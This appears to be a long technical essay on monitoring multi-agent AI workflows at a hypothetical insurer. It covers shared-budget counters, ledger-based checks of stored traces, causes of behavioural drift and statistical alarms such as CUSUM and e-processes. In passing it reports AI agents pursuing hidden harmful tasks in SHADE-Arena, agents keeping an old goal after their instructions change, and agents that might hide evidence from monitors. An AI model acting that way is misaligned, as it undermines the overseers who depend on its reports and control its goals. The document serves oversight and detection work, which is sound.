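The postcode cap, the two $600,000 applications and Forrester's five messages all span several runs, so even a complete trace of one run is not enough to detect them. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents share an unspent budget of 10 units. Each may validly spend 6, but if both do, they spend 12 and exceed the budget. Repeatedly checking each other's work won't help while neither agent can see the total. *Global Coherence* recommends naming an owner for every limit that spans agents.

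For the insurer, the owner would be a counter for each postcode. Even a counter fails if runs read and update it in separate operations. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call the result a stale authorisation, because the system acts on a permission that was correct when given but no longer is.

Peng and Wu tested 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget that could cover only 50. Software that checked the budget first and recorded the spending afterwards let through 79 transfers on average. Cedar, an established policy engine, let through 81 when the calling program supplied the current total with each request. Peng and Wu's prototype, MasuGate, let through exactly 50, as did two conventional database methods. All three lock the budget, check it, record the transfer and only then release the lock, so the next check uses the new total.

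The insurer would have far fewer collisions than this test produced, because 5,000 applications a day is one every 17 seconds and most are for different postcodes. The risk is greatest when a broker submits applications for a whole shopping street at once.

Locking slows transfers, but not enough to matter for the insurer, which needs fewer than 0.06 a second. In Peng and Wu's tests, where each transfer took 10 milliseconds of protected work, one lock for everything allowed about 53 transfers a second, and separate locks for separate budgets allowed about 86. The slowdown can matter more in systems with many parallel agents. In a benchmark in *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), throughput under the PostgreSQL database's strictest isolation setting fell from 1,120 transactions a second with 16 workers to 310 with 128, because conflicting transactions kept having to restart.

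A lock becomes impractical when the workflow has to wait for a person. Suppose the insured total in a postcode is $18.5 million when the insurer refers a $1.2 million bakery to an underwriter, and a café then applies for $600,000. If the insurer locks the postcode until the underwriter decides, the café has to wait. If it leaves the postcode unlocked and accepts the café, the total rises to $19.1 million and the bakery no longer fits under the limit, even if the underwriter approves it. The insurer can instead reserve $1.2 million for the bakery when it refers the case. This raises the counter to $19.7 million, so the insurer refuses the café immediately, and it releases the reservation if the underwriter declines the bakery.

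Peng and Wu compared these options in a test where every pending approval had a competitor for the same budget. Rechecking the budget after approval always kept the total within the limit, but every approved transfer lost its place to the competitor. Reserving the budget prevented this in every case. The café's owner might reasonably object if a reservation for a bakery blocks the café's cover and the underwriter then turns the bakery down. Reservations therefore need an expiry time, and the insurer may prefer to put the café in a queue.

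Reservations based on estimates also waste capacity. In *Token Budgets* (2026), three agents shared an allowance of 60 units for model calls. Each was estimated to need 31, so only one could start. When each agent instead had its own allowance of 33, all three finished and used 69 units in total, or 23 each, so two would have fitted within the original 60. The insurer has less of this problem because it knows the insured value before it binds cover.

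Protecting one counter does not protect the others. In Peng and Wu's simulated purchasing workflow, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit kept its own count of daily agent costs correct in every trial. But it checked team budgets and stock only before a delay, so on average about 13 of the 72 purchases it completed relied on outdated figures. Peng and Wu's own system, MasuGate, completed about 71, all valid. They also designed the tests, which used scripts instead of live agents.

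A counter is also accurate only if it includes every relevant action and labels each one correctly. It will miss any policy that an administrator issues directly in the database. To catch the bakery split across two applications, the insurer needs a counter for each set of premises, and software that recognises "12 Mill Lane" and "Mill Lane Bakery, rear unit" as the same place. If the matching is too loose, it will combine separate businesses in one building and send them to an underwriter unnecessarily. The counter must also include all cover in force, since the owner could wait a month between the two applications.

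### Checking stored runs against rules written later

Some rules are written only after a run has taken place. After an incident, the insurer might want to know whether any agent had ever emailed an address that the applicant did not provide. A language model could answer by rereading every stored trace, but it would have to do so again for each new question. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested a method that avoids this rereading. One model reads each trace once, without seeing any policy, and writes a short factual account of what the agent did, which they call a ledger. Another model later checks each new policy using only the ledger.

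Nagarajan and colleagues used 900 traces from three test sets. In one of these, SHADE-Arena, agents do office work, and half of the selected runs include a hidden harmful task. The same 12-billion-parameter open model wrote the ledgers and checked them, giving each run a suspicion score. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a run that breaks the policy scores higher than one that complies. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

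Checking the ledger was significantly more accurate than having the same model reread the trace on four of eight sets of policies, and there was no significant difference on the other four. On SHADE-Arena policies that combine several facts, the ledger scored 0.777, compared with 0.706 when the same model reread the trace and 0.713 when a larger model did. Most of that gain came from a single policy, which forbids emailing anyone the user had not mentioned.

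For τ-bench policies that required counting orders or adding up payments, the larger model's AUC was 0.080 higher with rereading than with a ledger. This may be partly because ledgers lose detail. Nagarajan and colleagues examined 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, and the best type of ledger recorded that detail alongside the action in 71% of cases. Another type condensed ten purchases into one line and lost the amount. Because a ledger is a summary, it can cause the same problem as context collapse.

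How many tokens a ledger saves depends on how often the insurer asks new questions. Checking eight policies on one SHADE-Arena trace took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including those used to write it, and 240,000 by rereading the trace. For a single policy, the ledger took slightly more tokens than rereading, 34,000 compared with 30,100. If the insurer's traces were equally long, writing ledgers for a month's 150,000 runs would take about 4.8 billion tokens. Checking each new rule would then take about 0.3 billion, compared with 4.5 billion by rereading. This difference would be much smaller if the insurer could check many rules in one call when rereading.

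Neither method is accurate enough to pick out rare violations reliably. With the threshold set to flag at most 10% of compliant runs, the ledger method caught 60% of violations of the SHADE-Arena policies that combine several facts, and the larger model caught 45% by rereading. At the insurer's baseline of ten violations a day, a method as good as the ledger would find six and could raise about 500 false alarms. If people reviewed 50 of the flagged cases a day, they would find a violation roughly every other day, instead of every ten days with a random sample.

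Code that searches the trace is cheaper and usually better for rules with exact terms. When the logs recorded the details of each tool call, a list of calls extracted by fixed rules scored 0.963 on τ-bench policies that forbid a single action, compared with 0.938 for the ledger. But the list scored 0.496 on policies that required counting or adding, perhaps because a language model still had to do the arithmetic. The insurer could use code to add the amounts instead.

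Ledgers also did worse than rereading when the answer depended on the contents of messages or long files. In tests where customers could also use tools, some ledgers did not record whether the customer or the agent had taken an action. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger's writer. They advise organisations to keep the original traces, because every later check of the ledger will miss any fact it left out.

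## What drift is, and the evidence that it happens

Drift is a lasting change from the baseline in how often, or in what way, a workflow departs from current policy. When the insurer approved its workflow, ten of the 5,000 daily cases broke a rule. If 15 a day break one six months later, the workflow has got worse, although nobody could tell this from any single case. The workflow can also drift while the count stays at ten. If those ten used to be large risks that skipped the underwriter and are now applicants that nobody screened, the rate is still 0.2%, but the insurer may be covering firms it can't legally insure.

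An intake agent that drops a zero from one bakery's form has made an error, but it has drifted only if it now drops zeros more often than it did at approval. A constant rate of violations is not drift. An insurer that finds a steady ten violations a day, or 3,650 a year, unacceptable should not have approved the workflow. The daily count also varies by chance. If violations occur independently at an average of ten a day, about one day in twenty will have 16 or more, even though the underlying rate has not changed.

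Some changes in a model's performance recur at regular intervals. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports daily and weekly cycles in a test that gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. An insurer that compared a busy Monday with a baseline from a quiet Sunday could mistake such a cycle for drift.

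A change in the applicants can raise the violation rate even when the workflow stays the same. If ten of the 100 daily applications above $1 million skip the underwriter, as in the earlier compliance example, and a new broker doubles the number of large applications, the overall violation rate will double but the rate among large applications will still be 10%. The insurer has more violations to deal with, but to find out whether its agents have drifted, it has to compare violation rates among applications of similar size.

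The relation between risk scores and outcomes can change too. If many bakeries start charging delivery bikes indoors overnight, a score of 0.31 will correspond to more fires than it used to. Statisticians call this concept drift. The workflow still follows every rule, and the insurer learns of the problem from its claims, probably months later. Finally, an agent may adapt for good reasons. If a company register splits its records across two pages, the data-gathering agent has to make two searches instead of one, but it still complies with policy.

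### When the policy moves, or people see fewer cases

Suppose the insurer lowers the threshold for underwriter review from $1 million to $750,000 and nobody updates the gate. The agents behave as before, but if 60 applications a day fall between the two amounts, violations rise from 10 to 70 a day. This is drift because drift is defined relative to current policy. A monitor that only compared the agents' outputs with last month's would detect no change.

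To decide whether something is wrong, the insurer should keep the 0.2% it originally measured as its baseline, because 60 more businesses a day are getting cover without the review that the manual requires. If it applied the new rule to its old traces, the month of approval would also show 70 violations a day and the drift would disappear, since only the manual has changed. That comparison is useful for finding the cause, because it shows whether the rule or the behaviour changed.

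The opposite case is harder. Suppose the manual allows the pricing agent to refer any doubtful application to an underwriter but doesn't require it to. Of 250 applications a day that mention an earlier claim, the agent approves 175, refers 50 and declines 25. A few months later it approves 195, refers 30 and still declines 25. Referrals have fallen by 40%, but the agent has broken no rule, so by the definition the workflow has not drifted.

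The change is still worth checking, because the agent may have become better at resolving doubtful points from the documents, or it may have stopped detecting them. The only way to tell is to read some of the extra approvals. If the insurer relies on those referrals as a safeguard, it can write that into policy, for example by requiring the head of underwriting to approve any fall of more than a fifth, and the same change would then count as drift.

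### What makes a workflow change

The most obvious cause of drift is a vendor updating a model without changing its name. Customers can often request a model by an alias, a general name that points to whichever version is current. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` went through ten documented releases in 19 months. An insurer that had tuned its prompts for one of those versions would have been running them on another a few weeks later.

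Requesting a dated version helps, but the vendor can still change the safety filters, its own hidden instructions, the routing of requests or the numerical precision at which the model runs. Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documentation of nine vendors. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one that the vendor's safety tests describe. (One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence afterwards.)

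According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), the effects on customers include lower accuracy, more refusals, and output that other software can no longer read. A change of format can do a lot of damage in a workflow. If a new version writes "1.2m" where the old one wrote "1200000", a badly written gate might read the value as 1.2 and let the bakery through.

The insurer can also cause drift by editing a prompt or a tool. Removing one clarifying sentence from a prompt can leave the model to decide something the prompt used to settle. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a simulated investment fund. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently when the prompt said that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but struggled to follow it fully when the prompt left this out. Similarly, if a claims register began to report amounts in thousands,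 a model that still expected dollars would read a $90,000 fire claim as $90.

Stored memory can change an agent's behaviour even if nobody changes the model, prompt or tools. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them. If the pricing agent keeps notes on past cases, and one note records a sprinkler discount given without an inspection, the agent may treat it as a precedent, give the discount again and write another such note. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes this loop and adds that old material crowds out what is relevant to the current case. Both effects are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure them. Neither can carry over from one application to the next if every run starts with an empty memory.

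An agent can also adapt to another agent's output. If the data-gathering agent starts wording its summaries more confidently, the pricing agent may ask fewer questions, even though nobody has changed the pricing agent. A check on the pricing agent alone would then find the change in its behavior but miss the cause, which is in the data-gathering agent.

The last cause is growth in what an agent may do or how long it may try. If the insurer raises the number of attempts after a refusal from two to 20, the binding agent has ten times as many chances to find a proposal that passes the gate for the wrong reason. According to NAIC's minutes, AM Best told US regulators that when the UK AI Security Institute raised the computing budget for simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by 59% without any retraining. Underwriting is a very different task, but an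 insurer that approved a workflow under one budget hasn't measured how it performs under another.

### A simulated figure of 73 interactions

Rath makes the most specific published claim about how soon agents drift, reporting detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. Half of the results fell between 52 and 114. An interaction here is roughly one agent's turn, not a whole case.

Rath measures drift with an Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures in four groups:

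ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

C measures how consistent the agents' answers, reasoning and confidence are. T covers which tools they use, in what order and with what inputs. I covers coordination, such as how often agents agree and how many messages a handover takes. B covers the length of outputs, new kinds of error, and how often a person has to step in. Each is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions provide the baseline, and the index is then recalculated over a moving window of 50.

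Rath simulated all 847 workflows, modelling the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models from 2024 instead of collecting records from working systems. How fast the index falls, and therefore the median, depends on how fast the simulation makes agents deteriorate. The projected drop in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%, and the results for the remedies Rath tested also depend on the simulation's assumptions. Rath discloses that the workflows were simulated, but the figure of 73 is easy to quote without mentioning this.

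The figure also depends on the threshold. Rath's formal rule requires the index to stay below 0.75 for three windows in a row, but the median of 73 is based on the first time the index falls below 0.85. In the simulation, the index initially lost about 0.08 per 50 interactions. At that rate, starting from the untreated comparison group's value of 0.94, it would reach 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 120.

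The index may be more useful than the number. An insurer could calculate most of its parts from traces it already keeps. But the index measures any change, so it would fall if an agent correctly adopted a new underwriting rule, but not if the agent kept applying the old one.

### Agents that abandon or inherit a goal

To study goal drift, researchers put an agent built on a real model in an invented setting, give it a goal in its instructions, and measure whether it still pursues that goal many steps later. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), every agent tested drifted to some degree, over histories that could exceed 100,000 tokens. The agents appeared to copy patterns in their own history more as it grew longer.

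Menon and colleagues repeated the work with newer models. An agent runs a fund with the goal of maximising profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. It cannot do both. At each step, drift is

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / total budget

where A is the money in stocks that suit the goal and M is the money in stocks that oppose it. A fund entirely in suitable stocks scores 0, an even split scores 0.5, and a fund entirely in opposing stocks scores 1.

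Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no drift apart from small fluctuations, an improvement on the 2025 results. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over a fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, and run it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, mostly continued the drift. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

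This is the best evidence that one agent can pick up another's drift, but it comes from ten random variations of a single faulty history. The effect was much weaker in a second setting, an emergency-room queue, where only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over in the same way. The insurer would come closest to these conditions if it replaced a weak model with a stronger one mid-case and passed on the full conversation. Starting the new model with only the form and the verified fields would remove the bad example.

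In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had the same model run the fund for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to give it the opposite goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An agent with a long history might likewise keep applying the $1 million limit after the insurer lowers it to $750,000 in the agent's instructions. The models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

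Goal drift differs from drift as defined here. An agent that loses its goal at step 25 has gone wrong within one run, which counts as drift in the workflow only if such runs become more common than they were at baseline. The bakery's application takes about eight steps, so the insurer has less reason to worry about this kind of failure than a company whose agents work on one task for days.

### Commercial models measured again and again

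In the best-known measurement over time, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to test models daily. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. The study therefore showed that a new version can be worse at a task, but it did not show that a model changes under a fixed name.

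Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that vendors had not announced. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so they compared the averages of adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only very large jumps.

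The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Rates varied widely by provider. Fireworks had 2.2 a year per service, while OpenAI had none across 19 services. Nobody confirmed the individual changes, although one provider, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly. The method also doesn't show whether a change matters. A new graphics chip and a retrained model can both shift the probabilities, and neither necessarily makes an agent break a rule.

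*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured judgments directly, which is closer to what an underwriting agent produces. Five chatbot configurations scored the same 40 presidential actions and 15 proposed reforms twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. For most configurations, judgments made 25 days apart differed less than judgments from two vendors on the same day. Three changes in the services stood out against this stability.

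When Mistral's chatbot moved to a new system mid-month, its average confidence in its scores for the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 in a single step. The only visible signs of the move were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments only on the six days when it reported a different cutoff date for its training data. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in one week, then returned to normal on the day Anthropic released its successor, and Vasilyev could not establish why.

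The Opus episode shows why a change need not be permanent to count as "lasting". In five days, the insurer would handle 25,000 applications. It makes more sense to base the minimum length of a change on how many cases the insurer is willing to get wrong. However, Vasilyev used consumer chat products, which vendors change more than the dated versions that business customers can request.

Daily tests can also exaggerate drift. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran about 100 everyday tasks on leading models each day in the second half of August 2026, and the top three often swapped places. With 100 tasks, the score of a model that gets 80% right could vary by as much as four percentage points from day to day by chance alone, enough to reorder models that are close together. An earlier trial in July suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on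 29 July. The timing is consistent with those changes having caused the decline, but doesn't establish that they did.

These measurements are good evidence that model services change without notice and that some changes alter judgments. None of them counted policy violations or used live decisions at an insurer or a lender, so they do not give the insurer a rate of drift to plan for. AM Best cannot yet supply one either. It told regulators that it has no official process for gathering data on insurers' AI governance and learns most of what it knows from conversations.

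### Changes that a summary number hides

An insurer that does collect its own data can still miss a change by condensing it too far. The population stability index (PSI) is a common way to compare two sets of proportions, and *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes it as part of the standard tooling for monitoring language models. For each outcome, p is its share at baseline and q its share now:

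PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

The result is zero if nothing has changed, and 0.1 is usually treated as the first warning level. The table shows the formula applied to the 250 applications with an earlier claim.

| Outcome | Baseline | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 70% | 78% | 0.009 |
| Refer | 20% | 12% | 0.041 |
| Decline | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.050 |

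Underwriters now see 40% fewer of these cases, but the index is only halfway to its warning level of 0.1. If the missing referrals all became approvals, referrals would have to fall by about 54%, to 9.2%, for the index to reach that level.

The custom also doesn't adjust for the amount of data. In 30 days the insurer handles 7,500 of these applications, and referrals drop from 1,500 to 900. Chance would typically move that count by about 35, so the drop is certainly real. But the index would be the same 0.05 if the insurer had looked at only 50 applications with the same referral rates. Tracking the referral rate on its own, with a statistical alarm suited to the number of cases, would avoid both problems.

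Rath's index would do no better, because the rate at which people step in is only one of its 12 measures, with a weight of about 0.07. If that measure fell from 1 to 0 while the other 11 stayed at 1, the index would still be about 0.93, well above both of Rath's thresholds.

A model's total score can also stay the same while its individual answers change. Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, asked Gemini to classify 12 school mathematics tasks before and after an update. It got seven right both times, but three answers had changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. With 12 tasks and one attempt at each, some of those changes may have been due to chance.

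To find such swaps, the insurer can run the same stored applications through the old and new versions of its workflow and count how many get a different outcome. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift between versions in this way:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives to application x, such as approve, refer or decline. Suppose a new version approves 25 applications with fire claims that the old version referred, and refers 25 with water claims that the old version approved. The share of each outcome is unchanged, so the PSI is zero, but D is 50 out of 250, or 20%.

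Some disagreement is normal, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In Vasilyev's paired runs, Gemini switched between a favourable and an unfavourable score in almost 4% of cases when asked the same thing twice in a row, and the Claude models did so in less than 1%. The insurer should therefore run the old version twice first, then look for more disagreement than those two runs show.

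*RADE* treats a difference as a reason to inspect the case, not as a failure, since the new outcome may be better. D compares only the type of outcome, so it counts two versions as agreeing even if one approves the bakery for $120,000 and the other for $1.2 million.

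## Detecting drift across thousands of runs

Suppose the share of the insurer's cases that break a rule rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, or from 10 a day to 30. Because the daily count varies by chance, a monitor has to combine many cases and raise an alarm once the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

If the monitor raises an alarm on weak evidence, people will spend time investigating a healthy workflow and may stop taking alarms seriously. If it requires strong evidence, more customers will pass through a faulty workflow before the alarm. Statisticians describe false alarms by the average run length, the average number of cases before an alarm when nothing has changed, and weigh it against the detection delay.

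*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with simulated data whose average shifts after 500 observations. The shift is too small to see in a plot. With an alarm threshold of 2, the monitor detected it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

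### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, run once, has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the insurer ran one on each day's new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Many monitoring tools instead test a rolling window of recent data. Successive windows share most of their data, so this chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising as long as the tests continue.

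Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect on the scores of a language-model judge. After every new score, Li ran a z-test at the 5% level to compare the average of a rolling window of recent scores with the baseline. Li simulated 60 streams of only about 240 scores from each of two datasets. When the judge did not change, the test raised false alarms on 75% of streams from one dataset and 67% from the other. When the judge changed partway through, 16 of the 60 alarms on the first dataset and 10 of the 60 on the second came before the change.

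The simplest fix is a stricter daily limit. If the insurer checked all 5,000 cases and raised an alarm on any day with 19 or more violations, chance alone would cause a false alarm about every 140 days. Factories have long used this kind of rule, called a Shewhart chart. But it ignores earlier days, so two weeks with 17 violations every day would set off no alarm, even though that would be almost impossible if the true average were ten.

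### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence. Each case adds the logarithm of how much likelier its result is under the feared rate than under the baseline:

ℓ(violation) = ln(0.006 / 0.002) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

ℓ(clean case) = ln(0.994 / 0.998) ≈ −0.0040

The total never falls below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold, b:

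Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

Here xₙ is the result of case n, and W starts at zero. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces this version for yes-or-no results to Reynolds and Stoumbos in 1999.

One violation raises the total by 1.10, and about 274 clean cases bring it back down. At the baseline rate, violations are 500 cases apart on average, so the total usually returns to zero before the next one. At 0.6% they are about 167 cases apart, so the total climbs by an average of 0.006 × 1.10 − 0.994 × 0.0040, or about 0.0026, per case. Without the floor at zero, a long good period would push the total far below zero and hide a later change.

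For a maximum false-alarm rate of α per case, Xie and colleagues give a threshold of ln(1/α) and an approximate delay of

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / D

where D is the average gain per case after the change, here 0.0026. Suppose the insurer accepts at most one false alarm per 100 days on average. If it checks every case, 100 days contain 500,000 of them, so the threshold is ln 500,000, or 13.1. The delay is then about 5,050 cases, or one day.

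If people review only 50 random cases a day, they complete 5,000 reviews in 100 days, and the threshold is 8.5. Detection then takes about 3,280 reviews. That is fewer than 5,050, but completing them takes 66 days. With 20 extra violations a day, about 1,300 would occur before the alarm.

The 66-day delay is partly due to a cautious threshold. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, gives the same expression for the minimum delay of any method, but it is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. With the thresholds above, the insurer's false alarms would be more than a century apart. The insurer could instead simulate its unchanged workflow and lower the threshold until false alarms were about 100 days apart.

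| Rule | All 5,000 cases checked | 50 cases reviewed a day |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold ln(1/α) | 5,050 cases, 1 day | 3,280 reviews, 66 days |
| CUSUM, threshold set by simulation | About 2,300 cases, half a day | About 640 reviews, 13 days |
| Fixed daily limit | 19 violations, usually the first full day | 2 violations, about 27 days |

With 50 reviews a day, even a crude rule that raises an alarm whenever two violations appear on the same day detects drift sooner than the cautious CUSUM, and it would give a false alarm only about every 217 days. A well-tuned CUSUM halves the crude rule's detection delay because it also uses the days with a single violation.

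The accuracy of a simulation depends on the data behind it. In a separate test, Li calibrated two classical detectors on unchanged streams to give false alarms on about 10% of them. On new unchanged streams, one gave false alarms on 11.7% and the other on 26.7%.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that every check is correct. An insurer with a perfect automatic check would normally run it before binding and block violations, so the one-day figure applies mainly to checks that finish after binding. If an automatic judge misses half of all violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean cases, the change raises the share of flagged cases only from 1.10% to 1.29%. With the cautious threshold, detection would then take about 16 days, even though the judge checks all 5,000 cases a day.

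The calculation also treats cases as independent. If a broker sends a dozen applications on the same badly scanned form and the intake agent misreads them all, the total can jump from zero past 13.1 within minutes, even if the workflow hasn't changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that dependence is normal for deployed language models, because users, tools and earlier outputs all influence later outputs. The insurer could count each batch as one event. It could also set its threshold by replaying whole days of baseline cases, which keeps batches together.

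Finally, the insurer has to estimate its baseline violation rate and choose the higher rate it wants to detect. Ten violations in a single day of 5,000 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.10% to 0.37%. The CUSUM above climbs on average whenever the true rate exceeds 0.36%, so if the baseline were at the top of that range, it would eventually raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. A month of baseline data narrows the range to about 0.18% to 0.22%.

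If the feared rate is set too high, a CUSUM is slow to detect smaller rises. When violations rise only to 0.3%, the running total still falls on average, so the alarm sounds only when violations happen to cluster. That takes more than two months, even if every case is checked. A CUSUM designed for 0.3% would detect the rise in about 12 days.

### Evidence as winnings in a game

An e-process makes it easier to handle a change of unknown size. It treats monitoring as a betting game that starts with one unit of play money:

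Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(xₙ − p₀)), with K₀ = 1

Here xₙ is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean case, p₀ is the baseline rate, and λₙ is the stake. The monitor can use data from all earlier cases to choose the stake, but it must choose before observing case n and keep the stake small enough that the money never becomes negative.

If the violation rate is no higher than p₀, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence that the rate is higher. Ville's inequality (1939) limits the probability of the fortune ever reaching 1/α to α when the rate is no higher than p₀. Unlike with a repeated z-test, an insurer that raises an alarm at 100 units is guaranteed at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long or often it checks.

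With a stake of about 2.004, a violation triples the money and a clean case multiplies it by 0.996. The natural logarithms of 3 and 0.996 are about 1.10 and −0.0040, the same increments the CUSUM uses.

The game needs one adjustment for long-term use. After 100 quiet days at this constant stake, the money would have shrunk so far that it would take about 70 days of violations at 0.6% just to recover the original unit. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, provide a general framework for combining bets that start at different times. In one version, a new unit enters the game at every case, and the monitor tracks the total:

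Mₙ = (1 + Mₙ₋₁) × (1 + λₙ(xₙ − p₀)), with M₀ = 0

If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α cases. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's inequality because false alarms will eventually happen, but the monitor stays sensitive. CUSUM corresponds to tracking the most successful of these bets instead of their total.

To allow for changes of different sizes, the monitor can divide each new unit among several stakes, such as ones suited to rates of 0.3%, 0.6% and 2%. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that such a mixture keeps the false-alarm guarantee. With three equal shares, the threshold effectively rises by ln 3, which lengthens the one-day delay in the example by only about 8%.

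Similar methods work inside a single run. Dubey used CUSUM alarms, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes an e-process that tracks a verifier's scores.

### Changes that nobody defined in advance

All the methods so far require the insurer to decide what counts as a violation. If the data-gathering agent starts to write more confident summaries, counting violations will not reveal it. A measure of confident wording might, but the insurer would need to have expected that change. A very broad measure of "difference" responds weakly to any particular change.

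Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor revise its guess as it reads. Before each new text X, it uses earlier texts to choose a function f that should give higher values if the suspected change is real. It then bets on the difference between the new value and the average over m texts saved from before the change:

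r = f(X) − (f(Z₁) + … + f(Zₘ)) / m

A language model can propose f in words, such as "states that a building has sprinklers without naming an inspection". People can then read why the alarm went off, which they could not learn from a purely numerical measure.

The monitor must not use the saved texts to choose f, because it would then be comparing new texts with data to which f had already been fitted. Zhou and colleagues prove the false-alarm guarantee only as the saved set grows very large, but they report good control of false alarms with as few as 30 texts. On three real datasets, including notes from a clinical AI scribe, their adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

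Such an alarm shows only that the texts have changed, so somebody still has to read some of them to find out whether they have become worse.

### When the judge changes instead of the workflow

The insurer may use a language model to judge whether declined applicants got adequate explanations. A vendor update that makes this model stricter will raise measured violations even though the letters are as good as before, and one that makes it more lenient can hide a real decline in their quality. The first part of the problem, which Li calls attribution, is to work out whether the system or the judge has drifted.

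Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already scored. The current judge scores these items repeatedly. Because the items and the human scores stay the same, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge, not from a decline in the workflow.

In the main experiments, a cheap judge scored every live item and a stronger one scored 30% of them. A separate e-process for each combination of topic and quality measure watched for falling scores. After every five live items, the strong judge also scored one of 200 anchors, chosen at random. Li rescaled the gap between its score and the human score to a value g between 0 and 1, and compared it with the average gap at the start, q. Two bets covered the two directions:

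e = 1 + λ(q − g) for a harsher judge

e = 1 + λ(g − q) for a more lenient one

The monitor multiplies these factors over time, as in the game above. It attributes drift to the judge if the anchors set off an alarm before the live items do, or within a set number of items after the live alarm. Otherwise, it attributes an alarm on live items to a change in the system. Li calls the extra wait the guard window. It is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores of live items and may set off their alarm first.

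Li used 1,498 assistant responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each test stream had 1,200 items, any change came after item 300, and Li repeated each test with 60 random seeds. To create a more lenient judge, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. To create a harsher one, Li gave the original model a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

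| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed, judge wrongly blamed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Judge became more lenient, change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge became harsher, judge blamed (guard window of 300) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Only the system declined, system blamed | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

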